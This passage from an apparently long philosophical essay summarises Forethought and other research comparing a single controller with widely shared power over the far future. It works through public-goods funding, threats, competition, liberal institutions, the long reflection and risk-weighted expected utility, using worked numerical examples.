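A person who moves one unit to the shared good loses 1 and gains m, which is a net loss if m < 1. If all N people move one unit each, y rises by N, so each person loses 1 and gains mN. Joint funding therefore makes each person better off only if N > 1/m, and they break even if N = 1/m.

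If m = 0.001, people care a thousand times as much about their own projects as about the shared good. In a group of 100, if everyone gives up one unit, each person gets back shared goods worth 0.1 units to them, so they would all be better off keeping their resources. In a group of 10,000, each person gets back 10 units' worth. Because value is linear in resources, the larger group should agree to put everything into the shared good, whereas a dictator with the same preferences would put in nothing.

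Nobody knows how large m would be. Forethought guesses that it lies between one in a million and 1, with each order of magnitude equally likely. On that guess, the chance that joint funding is worthwhile is one in three for a group of 100, two in three for a group of 10,000, and almost 100% for a group of a million.

A more detailed example adds basic personal goods, such as food and shelter, which matter a great deal at first but much less as people get more of them. In this example, the world has $100 trillion, and people value a dollar spent on their own projects 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good.

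| Who decides | Basic goods | Own projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dictator | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Dividing the money does nothing for the shared good unless people also act together. When they do, each dollar a person gives up brings $10 billion of spending on the shared good, which they value twice as much as spending that dollar on their own projects.

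These results depend on people's preferences. Many people today seem to spend a fairly fixed part of their income on good causes, and they rarely give much more when they learn that a charity is more effective than they thought. People like that would contribute the same amount with or without an agreement, and the number of powerholders would make no difference. If private wants can be fully satisfied, a dictator can do better than a divided population. For example, if each person wants one galaxy for themselves and would use any others for the shared good, a dictator would keep only one galaxy, whereas ten billion people would keep half of the galaxies within reach unless they agreed to give those up too.

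The shared good may also be the wrong one. People might agree to leave most of space as a nature preserve, or to punish wrongdoers excessively. They might also prefer deals within smaller groups. In an example from Forethought, a nationalist values a dollar spent on the nation a hundred times as much as a dollar spent on what all humanity wants. If a billion of the world's ten billion people share this nationalism, the nationalist gets ten times as much value from pooling money with them as from pooling it with everyone. Even if all humanity cooperates, it might fund societies of happy humans when other kinds of minds could flourish far more on the same resources.

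Funding a good like that would not lead to a near-best future on a linear view, but it could still make the future much better. Suppose people with the right values own a thousandth of all resources and everyone else's private projects are worthless. The future then has 0.1% of the best possible value. If everyone instead funds a shared good that achieves 1% of the best possible value, the future is ten times better.

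### The free-rider problem

An agreement can fail even if it would benefit everyone who joins. In the group of 10,000, if everyone contributes one unit, each person gets 10 units of value from the shared good. A person who keeps their unit while the other 9,999 contribute gets 9.999 from the shared good plus the unit they kept, or almost 11. Everyone has the same incentive to keep their unit, so perhaps nobody will contribute.

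One possible solution is an *assurance contract*, which commits people to pay only if enough others sign. If the contract requires everyone to sign, nobody can free-ride, but one stubborn or mistaken person can block it. If it requires only 90% to sign, people may refuse in the hope that enough others will.

Forethought calculated how the 90% version would do if everyone decided at the same time. With 1,000 people and m = 0.01, each person signs with a probability of about 89.5%, and the contract succeeds about a third of the time. With 100 million people, it succeeds 99% of the time if m is 0.001. If m is 0.00001, it succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, even though each person would get $900 of benefit for the dollar they paid if it succeeded.

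Forethought at first expected superintelligent AI to make voluntary deals to fund a shared good work, but came to doubt it. People who foresee a request for money could alter their own minds so that they no longer care about the good, and the organisers would then leave them out of the deal. If everyone did this, nobody would be left to pay. The organisers could promise in advance to include anyone who had ever cared, but then each side would have a reason to commit first. Forethought spent less time on arrangements with several rounds, in which people can see who paid earlier, so a voluntary solution may still exist.

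For now, Forethought favors taxation. Many people would share power, and one or a few governments would tax them all to fund shared goods that they vote for. This is a reason not to leave owners alone with their galaxies or divide humanity into millions of independent states. The drawback is that people with unusual values would pay for goods they don't care about and might never win enough votes to fund their own.

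A dictator has no free riders to worry about but usually has no reason to fund the shared good. Forethought describes one possible exception, called *evidential cooperation in large worlds*. According to evidential decision theory, people should treat their own choices as evidence about what others who reason like them will choose. Suppose the universe, or a wider multiverse, contains a vast number of such agents, each with a different private project but all somewhat valuing the same shared good. Whether a dictator funds the shared good or keeps the money is then evidence that the others are doing the same.

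If this reasoning is right, a dictator could have as much reason to fund shared goods as a member of an enormous group would, and sharing power would lose much of this advantage. But the dictator would have to accept a contested decision theory and believe that enough distant agents reason similarly. Forethought's writers disagree about how large the effect would be.

### Threats and extortion

An ordinary trade leaves both sides at least as well off, by their own standards, as if they had never met. But if one group commits to creating something that another group hates unless that group hands over resources, the threatened group ends up worse off whether or not it gives in.

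Ord describes a milder, related problem, in which someone who thinks animals don't matter starts eating meat hoping that others will pay them to stop. Ord doubts that this could make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers they believed did more harm than good. Refusing to pay is much less attractive when the other side has committed to doing something terrible. Researchers have published little about such threats because they worry that spreading their work could make threats more likely, and Forethought acknowledges that it has not looked into the problem closely.

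The harm from carried-out threats depends on how heavily bad things weigh against good ones. Forethought considers a future in which carrying out threats takes up 1% of all resources. If the worst use of a resource is as bad as the best use is good, a future that would have been worth 1 is worth 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98. If the worst use is a hundred times as bad as the best use is good, that future is worth 0.99 − 1, or −0.01, which is slightly worse than extinction.

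The loss is only 0.02 if the other 99% of resources go to their best use. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill guesses that the future is worth 0.05 to 0.1 on average if humanity survives. If a future would have been worth 0.05, the same threats reduce it to 0.05 × 0.99 − 0.01, or about 0.04. Threats that use 1% of all resources then remove about a fifth of the future's value, even though bad things count no more than good ones.

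On low-limit views that count bad things separately, a single terrible star system is enough to spoil the future. 1% of the resources within reach is far more than that, since even a billionth of them is about twenty galaxies.

Threats can also make the future less valuable even when nobody carries them out. People with the right values may be less willing than others to make threats. They could hand over most of their resources to prevent something terrible, and the future would then contain very little of what they value. Laws like those against blackmail and extortion might help, but existing laws don't cover every threat that would destroy value by somebody's standards. Forethought suspects that it would be hard to draw the line objectively. Powerholders also might not all agree to a system that prevented such threats, and the system might not last.

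A single controller has nobody to bargain with, so threats between powerholders are an argument for single control. But a controller might create terrible things for other reasons. If the two arrangements are otherwise equally good, then on a linear view, a 1% chance of a controller who puts everything to its worst possible use lowers expected value as much as powerholders who are certain to spend 1% of resources that way. Counting bad things more heavily makes both risks worse by the same factor. Herd put the chance of a truly horrible outcome under one ruler at 1–10%. Most horrible rulers would probably stop well short of the worst possible use of everything, but if the chance were 10% and one in ten horrible rulers went that far, the risk would be as large as the risk from threats that consume 1% of resources.

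Low-limit views that count bad things separately are less favorable to sharing power. On these views, the comparison depends on the chance that anyone carries out a threat at all. With thousands of independent powerholders, that chance could easily be higher than the chance that one controller would create something terrible, unless the powerholders can enforce a prohibition. Extortion matters less to the comparison because, at worst, it leaves people who have the right values with nothing, which is what they would have under almost any single controller.

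### What trade achieves on different moral views

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill judge how likely trade is to lead to a mostly-great future under each main type of moral view. They assume that at least a small share of powerholders have the right values and that nothing else prevents powerholders from trading. In the middle column, threats that are carried out take up a small but meaningful share of resources.

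| Moral view | If people carry out threats | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Low limit on goods, added together with bads of similar weight | Likely | Likely |
| Low limit on goods, added together with bads that weigh much more | Unlikely | Likely |
| Low limit on goods, with bads counted separately | Unlikely, and the future may be worth zero or less | Likely |
| Linear, with bads of similar weight | Doubtful, unless unusually resource-compatible with other views | Doubtful, for the same reason |
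| Linear, with bads that weigh much more | Unlikely | Doubtful |

Bounded views whose limit covers the whole universe belong with the linear ones, because they behave in nearly the same way.

Preventing threats would therefore make a great difference on several views that trade could satisfy with few resources if there were no threats. It wouldn't solve the main problem on linear views, which is that too many people want the same resources for different things.

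The last column may overstate the prospects for views that count bad things separately. People can create terrible things for convenience rather than as a threat, such as digital servants who suffer. Trade could prevent this only if someone paid every such person to stop, and the payments would give other people a reason to start. A shared prohibition seems much more likely to work.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. Some of the arguments about convergence and trade raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and closer analysis lowered it to the current 5–10%. He therefore expects most of the possible value to be lost, even though he thinks trade is the most likely route to a mostly-great future.

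### Majority bans

Buying a galaxy doesn't help people if a majority has banned what they want to do with it. Forethought compares such bans to most rich countries' laws against MDMA and psychedelics. Most people don't value these drugs highly, but some do, and the drugs are arguably not very harmful to society. MacAskill suggests that, from a hedonist's point of view, these countries have arguably banned the best goods money can buy.

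A ban on the best use of resources does the most damage on views where a few uses are far better than the rest. If the best use is illegal and the best legal one is a hundredth as good, people with the right values lose 99% of what they could have achieved with each galaxy. They can't make up for this by buying more galaxies, since even the whole universe, used legally, would have only 1% as much value as the best outcome.

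In principle they could buy an exemption instead. A majority that will never visit a distant galaxy shouldn't need much compensation for allowing something there that it mildly dislikes. But voters generally can't sell their votes, though they can sometimes swap them. Ord describes websites that let Americans in safe and swing states swap votes in the 2000 and 2004 presidential elections. A federal appeals court later ruled this legal as long as no money changed hands. An independent senator who holds the balance of power can also support several government bills in return for the one policy they care about most. Such swaps give more weight to strong preferences, but a group with one vote in 10,000 has very little to offer.

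A controller who doesn't care about the best goods won't produce them, and may have no reason to let anyone else do so. In the auction model, when altruists and rivals each make up one powerholder in 10,000, sharing power widely gives an expected value of about 0.5, against 0.0001 for a random controller. Even if a ban would leave the future worth nothing, the random controller would be the better choice only if the probability of a ban were above 99.98%. If a tenth of powerholders are rivals, the expected value of sharing power falls to about 0.001, and a 90% chance of a ban is enough to cancel its advantage. A chance that high is plausible if nearly everyone finds the minority's plans repugnant and a single law covers all of space.

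## Whether competition and institutions lead toward the target or away from it

Trade can help people with the right values only if such people exist, and the premise about steering adds that they must act together. Wings evolved without any animal trying to invent them, which seems to count against both conditions. If something in society favored good futures as natural selection favored wings, a near-best future might not need a single controller, or anyone who wanted it.

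### Reaching a target without aiming at it

Forethought looks for a link between what people want for themselves and what is good overall, similar to the way wings evolved because flying helped animals leave more descendants. Economic growth gives some hope that such a link exists. Hardly anyone in history set out to make the whole world rich, but people who wanted wealth for themselves and their families did so anyway, because trade and cooperation can enrich both sides. On some moral views, pursuing one's own good could work the same way. Suppose only wellbeing matters, it consists of good experiences, and people who have a good experience tend to recognise it as good. Then people who wanted the best life for themselves would keep moving toward the best experiences there are.

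Even then, they might stop well short of the target. The best experiences may be possible only for minds so different from ours that nobody could come to have one and remain the same person. People have no self-interested reason to create such minds and little to create billions of extra happy lives, and they may have one to create miserable digital servants.

Some good things are also useful for almost any purpose. If knowledge is valuable in itself, people will produce some value whatever their goals are, since any ambitious plan involves learning things. But people usually produce less of something if they want it only as a means. Someone who reads to be well informed will own fewer books than a collector, who also buys books they will never read.

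Forethought therefore thinks a future driven by self-interest could be far better than the present and still achieve only a fraction of the possible value. This supports part of the premise about steering, because somebody probably has to want the right things, but it doesn't show that they have to control everything.

### What competition selects for

Competition can also lead away from the target if the traits that help people and organisations spread don't also make the future good. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the term *evolutionary future* for one where competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi's example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers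 died, moved away or took up farming, and humanity never had a way to choose whether to make the change.

Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) is the main statement of this worry about the long-term future. Bostrom argues that evolution could keep producing complex and intelligent systems while eliminating every kind of being we care about. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom's later work, digital minds in economic competition lose the capacity for conscious experience because it doesn't help them compete.

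A group with a small growth advantage can come to own most resources if the competition lasts long enough. If it starts with a millionth of all resources, and its resources grow 1% a year faster than everyone else's, it will own half of everything after about 1,400 years. Forethought notes that such competition could favor good values, since people who care about future generations may save more and have more children. But people who want to own galaxies forever, or to spread a mistaken ideology, can be just as patient. And if the first settlers permanently claim all of space, patient altruists may not have time to win out.

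Carlsmith (2025), in the talk *Can goodness compete?*, separates two problems that people often confuse. The first is a *negative-sum* race, in which competition leaves everybody worse off by their own standards. For example, rivals might use up much of space's resources in a rush to claim them first. They would all prefer to go slower, so they have a reason to agree to do so, and better technology may make such agreements easier to enforce.

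The second problem is that some values may themselves give an agent a competitive advantage. Often someone with good values can copy a rival's methods. A utilitarian and a paperclip maximiser could gather resources in the same way and differ only in how they eventually used them. But copying doesn't work against what Carlsmith calls *locusts*, agents that only want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Nobody who wanted to use the galaxy would do that, so if whoever arrives first keeps what they find, the locust could end up with most of space. An agreement to slow down wouldn't help either, because the locust doesn't want to slow down. Less exotic agents could have similar advantages if they are willing to lie and steal, or don't consider whether their methods cause suffering.

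It is unclear how much this would reduce the future's value. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk guessed that doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20% of the future's expected value, but thought serious precautions would be necessary if defenders in space lack a strong enough advantage over attackers. Carlsmith isn't sure a world of locusts would be worthless, because they would probably have to be very intelligent, and intelligence might bring consciousness.

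Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require a good deal of control over competition, at least to stop locusts, and finds this frightening. An authority that can stop people from creating certain minds, or from becoming too powerful, could also end experiment and learning. A narrow ban would be less dangerous. When someone in the audience suggested allowing every set of values except the locusts', Carlsmith agreed that this would help if few other values have the same kind of advantage.

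None of these remedies requires a single controller. Bostrom argued that, under some conditions, only a globally coordinated policy could control evolution, but many powerholders could agree on such a policy. Assadi lists three conditions that could each prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or defenses so effective that communities can ignore their competitors. The world government could be elected or run by a dictator. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions are missing, and each condition has an even chance of being met if the earlier ones fail, then the probability of an evolutionary future is at least one in eight.

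### Powerholders who could destroy everything

Sharing power also makes it more likely that at least one powerholder wants to do something catastrophic. In one version of Forethought's model of auctioned galaxies, there are also *destroyers*, and a single destroyer makes the future worthless. A destroyer might set off a physical process that wrecks the universe, or start a race that wastes most of what space contains. As a wild guess, Forethought puts the share of destroyers between one person in 10,000 and one in 100 million, with each order of magnitude equally likely.

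If altruists and rivals each make up one person in 10,000, that guess gives these results.

| Number of powerholders | Chance that none is a destroyer | Expected value without destroyers in the model | Expected value with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 91% | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 100,000 | 69% | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 1 million | 44% | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 100 million | 2% | 0.50 | 0.01 |

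Up to about 10,000 powerholders, adding people mainly improves the chance of including an altruist. After that, the group probably has one already, and each new member mostly adds risk. Forethought reaches the same figure of about 10,000 when it averages over different rates of altruists and rivals. Destroyers are therefore a reason to prefer thousands of powerholders to millions, but not to prefer a single powerholder. Even with 100 million powerholders, the expected value in this model is more than a hundred times the 0.0001 expected from a random controller.

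Forethought also doubts that one actor could do this much damage. The most plausible way would be to settle a distant region and work there in secret until it was too late to intervene. The other powerholders would very likely foresee this, and could refuse to let anyone leave the solar system without a verifiable commitment. If a lone destroyer has only a one-in-ten chance of succeeding, the expected value is about 0.47 with a million powerholders and 0.43 with 10,000, so the larger group is better after all.

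### The case for liberal institutions

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib, in *Liberalism Forever* (2026), argue that people who think good futures are a narrow target have paid too little attention to institutions. They think the far future should have markets and democratic governments that step in where markets fail, as liberal societies do now. They compare today's pessimists to Marx, who noticed real problems in early industrial economies, such as downward pressure on wages and the accumulation of capital, and predicted a crisis. Liberal countries avoided that crisis, partly by building welfare states. Nobody could have planned this in detail, or guessed that jobs like coal mining would give way to jobs like operating ultrasound machines.

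Goldstein and Salib argue that a superintelligent planner wouldn't make markets unnecessary, because markets draw information out of people as well as combining it. Workers and consumers can't put much of what they know into words, and some of their preferences may not exist until they face real choices at real prices. Markets also move resources to whoever will pay most for them, regardless of who owned them first, so Goldstein and Salib are less worried than Forethought that the first to reach distant galaxies will keep them. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, but their companies don't dominate the world today.

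They also think Forethought is too pessimistic about trade between groups with linear values. If one civilisation specialised in propulsion and another in computing, both would get more out of the resources they own. But this wouldn't change whose values direct most of those resources. If people with the right values own 1% of space, better technology brings them closer to 1% of the best possible value. To get beyond that, they would have to sell the others an invention in exchange for galaxies, and the others would probably have AI systems that could invent it too.

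Democracy gives leaders a reason to spend money on things that benefit everyone. A dictator can stay in power by enriching a few key supporters, but a leader who needs the votes of half the electorate can't afford large gifts for each voter and does better to provide roads and schools. Elections also correct errors, because voters can remove bad rulers and reverse bad policies without bloodshed. Voters only have to know that things are going badly, not which policy is best. Votes, legislatures and minority rights also help people with different values to compromise, which could matter even more once there are many new kinds of minds. Goldstein and Salib concede that one traditional argument for democracy, that large electorates make accurate judgments, will probably weaken as technology improves everyone's predictions.

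These benefits depend on leaders needing voters. In an interview with Forethought, Goldstein and Salib discuss how advanced AI could make autocracy more competitive, since a ruler with loyal AI officials and soldiers might not need human supporters. Giving each AI system a vote could cause a different problem, because if copies were cheap, whoever bought the most computing power could win every election. Goldstein and Salib suggest constitutional rules that limit AI systems' total share of the vote or require new systems to have varied political views.

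Their defense of liberalism also relies on defining welfare as satisfied preferences. Carlsmith assumes that good futures need at least some powerful agents who care about good things. Goldstein and Salib disagree, since markets raise social welfare even when everyone in them is selfish. But they admit that markets might not promote welfare if it consists of objective goods such as pleasure, art or friendship. This concession matters because the argument against sharing power assumes that most people want the wrong things, and an efficient market will help people get what they want, even if that is a galaxy full of shrines to themselves.

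### What error correction can find and fix

Voters can only correct an error they notice. They notice wars and recessions, but people in a common-sense utopia would have nothing to complain about, even if their society achieved only a billionth of the value it could have. The missing value might lie in beings who don't exist or experiences nobody has ever had, and no government will lose an election over those. Elections are therefore much better at getting a society out of conditions its members hate than at turning a pleasant future into a near-best one.

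Markets can do slightly more, because they sometimes reveal preferences that buyers didn't know they had. Before anyone sold recorded music, few people could have said how much they would pay for it. A future company might similarly offer a new kind of experience that customers find better than anything they had known. But markets won't reveal how good a life is if no customer could live it.

Error correction is also unreliable when victims can't complain, as with farmed chickens or digital servants designed to be content. Somebody else has to take up their cause and persuade a majority. Goldstein and Salib think open societies encourage this. People can protect their moral views by isolating themselves, but the views may then die with them. If they preach instead, they have to listen to replies and might change their minds. Goldstein and Salib conclude that moral views will improve if open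 exchange favors true ideas over catchy ones. That condition may well not hold, and the argument also assumes that people lose a lot by isolating themselves, which might not be true of someone who owns a galaxy.

Goldstein and Salib's own proposal for AI voters could go wrong in the same way. If AI systems matter morally, a constitutional limit on their votes might be a terrible mistake, and it would restrict the influence of the voters with the most reason to repeal it.

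Other mistakes are permanent even if everyone comes to regret them. Extinction can't be reversed, and a bad rule for dividing space may be impossible to change once the owners have settled and can defend what they have. Goldstein and Salib doubt that values will become locked in permanently, because some arguments for this assume an institution with unchallenged military and economic power. They argue that no such institution has ever existed and that liberal democracies are designed to prevent one. But thousands of secure owners could also make the future hard to change, even if none of them dominated the others.

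Suppose a society faces five irreversible decisions and has an 80% chance of getting each one right. If the decisions are independent, it gets all five right only about a third of the time, however good its later elections are. It could do better by delaying the decisions until people know more. If that raised each chance to 95%, it would get all five right 77% of the time. A single controller could also wait, but if they didn't and made a mistake, nobody could remove them before they made another.

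### Viatopia and the long reflection

Ord and MacAskill have proposed a *long reflection*, a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other stars. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, Hanson (2021) collects proposed lengths ranging from centuries to millions of years.

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes the more general idea of a *viatopia*, an intermediate stage in which society is well placed to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. A teenager who doesn't know what to do in life can still tell that a good education will help. Similarly, a society can aim for abundance, a low risk of catastrophe, debates in which better arguments win, and the ability to avoid wars, without knowing where it will end up. MacAskill contrasts this with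 designing a perfect society in advance, which people have always done badly, and with solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which gives little guidance if superintelligence brings many huge problems at once.

Goldstein and Salib worry that both proposals sound liberal but could be illiberal in practice. Their objection to viatopia concerns MacAskill's more formal definition, on which a viatopia has at least half the expected value of a guaranteed best feasible future. Suppose a small group with good morals could seize power, with a 20% chance of creating a society worth 0.5, while liberal institutions are certain to lead to one worth 0.45. If a failed attempt leads to a future worth nothing, seizing power has an expected value of 0.1, but it is the only strategy that could reach viatopia. Goldstein and Salib aren't sure which strategy MacAskill's view recommends. They care only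 about expected value, so they would choose the liberal strategy even if it led to a society worth 0.15.

The example shows why nobody should simply maximise the chance of reaching viatopia, just as nobody should simply count near-best futures. But MacAskill could accept this and still use viatopia to describe what a society should work toward. Goldstein and Salib expect liberal institutions to provide most of the features on MacAskill's list.

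Goldstein and Salib object that the long reflection is hard to reconcile with economic growth. At 3% a year, an economy becomes more than 360 times larger in two centuries, and growth on that scale changes everything else. Keeping the world stable for that long might mean banning AI development and space settlement. If the long reflection doesn't require such stability, they think liberal societies have already been engaged in one for centuries, and they don't see what the proposal adds. An AI system could instead do all the reflecting in an hour, but people would then either have to obey its conclusions, which would be illiberal, or be free to reject them, which they might well do if the conclusions were strange.

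An agreement not to claim other star systems yet would be much less drastic than a ban on growth, since people could still develop the whole solar system. But it would be hard to enforce for a long time. A government powerful enough to stop every interstellar launch for ten thousand years would be very difficult to remove, and might itself lock in the values of whoever ran it.

A more recent essay, *The Long (Self-)Correction*, gives reasons to wait anyway. It argues that humans have no workable moral framework, are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and don't realise how bad they are. Fixing these flaws would take a long time and might not succeed. If this is right, it would be a mistake to let today's voters settle the future for good, and at least as bad to leave it to one person with the same flaws.

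### Dissent and rare moral views

Sharing power may also help people come to better values. Someone who seizes power alone may hear only flattery, but powerholders with different outlooks can argue as equals. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from increasing the number of powerholders from one to somewhere between 10 and 100. How much their outlooks differ matters more than their number, so a coup by an AI company and a government faction together would be better in this respect than a coup by either alone.

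Larger groups are also more likely to include people who champion rare moral views. Forethought thinks this makes adding people worthwhile up to about 10,000 powerholders. A group that large will probably contain a *superreflector*, Forethought's term for someone who has AI systems make the best case for every known set of values and invent millions of new ones. Forethought guesses that between one person in ten and one in 10,000 would be a superreflector. Once a group includes one, it has less need for people who hold rare views themselves.

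A single controller could also be a superreflector. If each order of magnitude in that range is equally likely, a random controller has about a 1.4% chance of being one. The chance that a group includes at least one is about 12% with ten people, 42% with a hundred and 97% with 10,000. But a superreflector in a group has to persuade the others, while a controller can act on a new insight immediately.

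Controllers who aren't superreflectors could still copy some of the benefits of shared power. They could allow markets, which would still reveal what buyers want, and let different regions try different ways of life. They could also hire critics or tell AI systems to argue against them. Herd hopes that secure rulers would ask for such criticism, but they could stop listening whenever it became unpleasant. Equals are harder to ignore because they have resources and can refuse to cooperate. A ruler could give critics permanent positions and their own AI systems, but critics who could never lose these would be powerholders themselves. Since most of the benefit of dissent comes from the first 10 to 100 people, the ruler wouldn't have to share power very widely to get it.

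## How much expected value a risk-averse evaluator should give up

A cautious person might prefer to share power even if a single controller offered higher expected value, because a reliable result can seem better than a small chance of a near-best future and a large chance of almost nothing. How much expected value they should give up depends on how they measure value. If they measure it by their preferences among gambles, they should give up none, because that measure already accounts for their caution.

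### Caution that the value scale already contains

Forethought's scale measures futures by gambles, so someone who dislikes risking extinction gives a decent future a higher number. Every expected value they calculate then already includes their caution. Orthodox decision theory treats all risk aversion this way. Mogensen (2022) explains in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* that the theory allows people to be risk-averse about a good only if each further unit of it is worth less to them than the last.

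Discounting a gamble again for risk would contradict the evaluator's own ranking. Suppose they judge some future to be as good as a gamble with a 20% chance of the best feasible future and an 80% chance of extinction, so that this future is worth 0.2. If they then lower the gamble's value to 0.04 because it is risky, they will prefer the future to a gamble they had just judged equally good.

The same mistake is easy to make with resources. Suppose the value of the future is the square root of the share of resources that people use well. A controller has a 20% chance of using everything well and otherwise achieves nothing, so the expected value is 0.2. Sharing power has the same expected value if people are then certain to use 4% of resources well, since the square root of 0.04 is 0.2. An evaluator who also squared the controller's chance of success, to allow for risk, would accept sharing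 power even if people were certain to use only 0.16% of resources well. Someone could believe both that extra resources matter less and less and that small chances deserve less weight, but they would need a separate reason for each.

A discount on top of expected value therefore requires a theory that drops the mixing condition, which decision theorists call *independence*, and a way to measure value without gambles. Richard Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, gives an example that has both. Sheila is a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species, whether it is her first or her two-hundredth. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected pleasure, but Pettigrew thinks she could rationally choose the sure 49,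 even though the hundredth species would matter to her as much as any other.

On a linear view, the share of resources that people put to the best use can serve as the measure of value, as the number of birds does in Sheila's case. A future that uses a fifth of its resources perfectly and wastes the rest is worth 0.2, regardless of anyone's attitude to risk. The numbers below measure value this way, with extinction still at 0 and a best feasible future at 1, although not every moral view would accept this scale.

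### Risk-weighted expected utility

The best-known theory that allows this kind of caution is *risk-weighted expected utility*, which the philosopher Lara Buchak developed most fully in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). The weight it gives an outcome depends on both the outcome's probability and its rank among the possible outcomes.

To apply it, list the possible outcomes from worst to best as v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on. Start with the worst, which the evaluator is sure to do at least as well as. Then add each improvement on it, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of getting at least that far:

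REU = v₁ + r(P₂)(v₂ − v₁) + r(P₃)(v₃ − v₂) + …

Here P₂ is the chance of an outcome at least as good as v₂, P₃ is the chance of one at least as good as v₃, and r is the evaluator's *risk function*, which rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. If r curves upward, as r(p) = p² does, the evaluator is risk-averse and gives unlikely improvements less weight than their probability.

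With r(p) = p², the result is what the evaluator would get on average if they played the gamble twice, independently, and had to keep the worse outcome.

Pettigrew and Mogensen apply the theory to human extinction. The calculations below apply it to the choice between a single controller and pluralistic control. They use invented numbers, and r(p) = p² unless another function is named.

Suppose first that a controller has a 20% chance of producing a best feasible future, worth 1, and otherwise produces one worth nothing. The expected value is 0.2. The risk-weighted value is 0 + 0.2² × 1, or 0.04, so the evaluator considers the gamble exactly as good as a guaranteed future worth 0.04, which is the gamble's *certainty equivalent*.

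Suppose that the controller could also do great harm. There is a 10% chance of a future worth −1, a 70% chance of one worth 0 and a 20% chance of one worth 1. The expected value is 0.1, which makes the gamble better than extinction. The chance of getting at least 0 is 90% and the chance of getting 1 is 20%, so the risk-weighted value is −1 + 0.9² × 1 + 0.2² × 1, or −0.15. This evaluator would therefore prefer extinction, because squaring these chances raises the terrible future's weight from 10% to 19% and lowers the best future's from 20% to 4%.

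Pluralistic control might have a 5% chance of leading to a future worth −1 and a 95% chance of leading to one worth 0.2. Its expected value would then be 0.14, and its risk-weighted value would be −1 + 0.95² × 1.2, or about 0.083. The risk-averse evaluator would therefore prefer it to either controller, while one who maximizes expected value would prefer the controller who can do no harm.

### The break-even rule

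Suppose a controller succeeds with probability p, which gives a future worth 1, and otherwise produces one worth 0. The expected value is p. Suppose pluralistic control is certain to deliver a fraction k of that, so that its value is kp. The risk-weighted value of the controller is r(p), and pluralistic control is therefore better when kp > r(p), or

k > r(p)/p.

If r(p) = p², this condition simplifies to k > p. When a controller has a 20% chance of success, the evaluator prefers any shared arrangement that guarantees more than 20% of the controller's expected value. When the chance is 1%, the arrangement only has to guarantee more than 1%. Fragile value makes the controller's success less likely, so it gives this evaluator a reason to give up more expected value for a reliable result, although it is usually taken as a reason for unified control.

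How much expected value a risk-averse evaluator should give up depends heavily on the risk function. The table gives the smallest share of the controller's expected value that pluralistic control must guarantee. It includes the rough estimate of 1 in 230 for a controller chosen at random.

| Controller's chance of success | r(p) = p^1.1 | r(p) = p^1.5 | r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 87% | 50% | 25% |
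| 1 in 10 | 79% | 32% | 10% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1 in 230 | 58% | 6.6% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 1 million | 25% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

An evaluator with the mildest of these functions gives up an eighth of expected value to avoid a controller with a one-in-four chance of producing the best future, and about two fifths to avoid a controller chosen at random. An evaluator with r(p) = p² would accept a guaranteed future worth 0.00002 times as much as the best one in place of a 1-in-230 chance of the best one. That gives up more than 99% of expected value, which some people will take as a sign that squaring is too cautious.

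Even squaring probabilities doesn't justify the common preference for a modest utopia over a small chance of a much better future. On a linear view, an ideal society confined to the Milky Way is worth one 20-billionth as much as a best feasible future, so an evaluator with r(p) = p² would still give it up for any chance of that future greater than about 1 in 140,000. People who find that absurd probably object to the linear view itself, and more risk aversion won't resolve that objection.

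The rule assumes that a controller who fails achieves nothing. If failure is worth something, the controller's prospect is less risky than the rule implies. In the earlier example, where failure is worth 0.05 and a pluralistic future is worth 0.3, the chance of success that the controller needs rises from about 26% for a risk-neutral evaluator to about 51% for one with r(p) = p².

Allowing for such failures also limits the effect of fragility. With a 20% chance of success and failures worth 0.05, pluralistic control must guarantee 37% of the controller's expected value. If the chance of success falls to 1%, with failures still worth 0.05, it must guarantee 84%. In that case most of the controller's expected value comes from failure, which is almost certain, so there is little risk left to avoid. The simple rule works only when failures are worth much less than the chance of success. That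 is a fair assumption if value is so fragile that nearly every mistake ruins the future.

Pluralistic control is also a gamble. Suppose it produces a moderately good future with probability q and otherwise a future worth nothing. With r(p) = p², the evaluator multiplies its expected value by q to account for risk, and the condition becomes k > p/q. If the controller's chance is 20% and q is 50%, pluralistic control must deliver more than 40% of the controller's expected value, compared with 20% when its result was certain. If q is also 20%, the two gambles are equally risky and the evaluator gives up no expected value.

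A chance of disaster under shared power has a larger effect. Suppose the pluralistic future is worth 0.2 but has some chance of being worth −1 instead, while a single controller has a 20% chance of producing a future worth 1 and otherwise does no harm. The risk-averse evaluator prefers pluralistic control if the chance of disaster is below about 7%, and the single controller if it is higher. If large-scale threats between powerholders are more likely than cruelty by a single controller, risk aversion favors the single controller.

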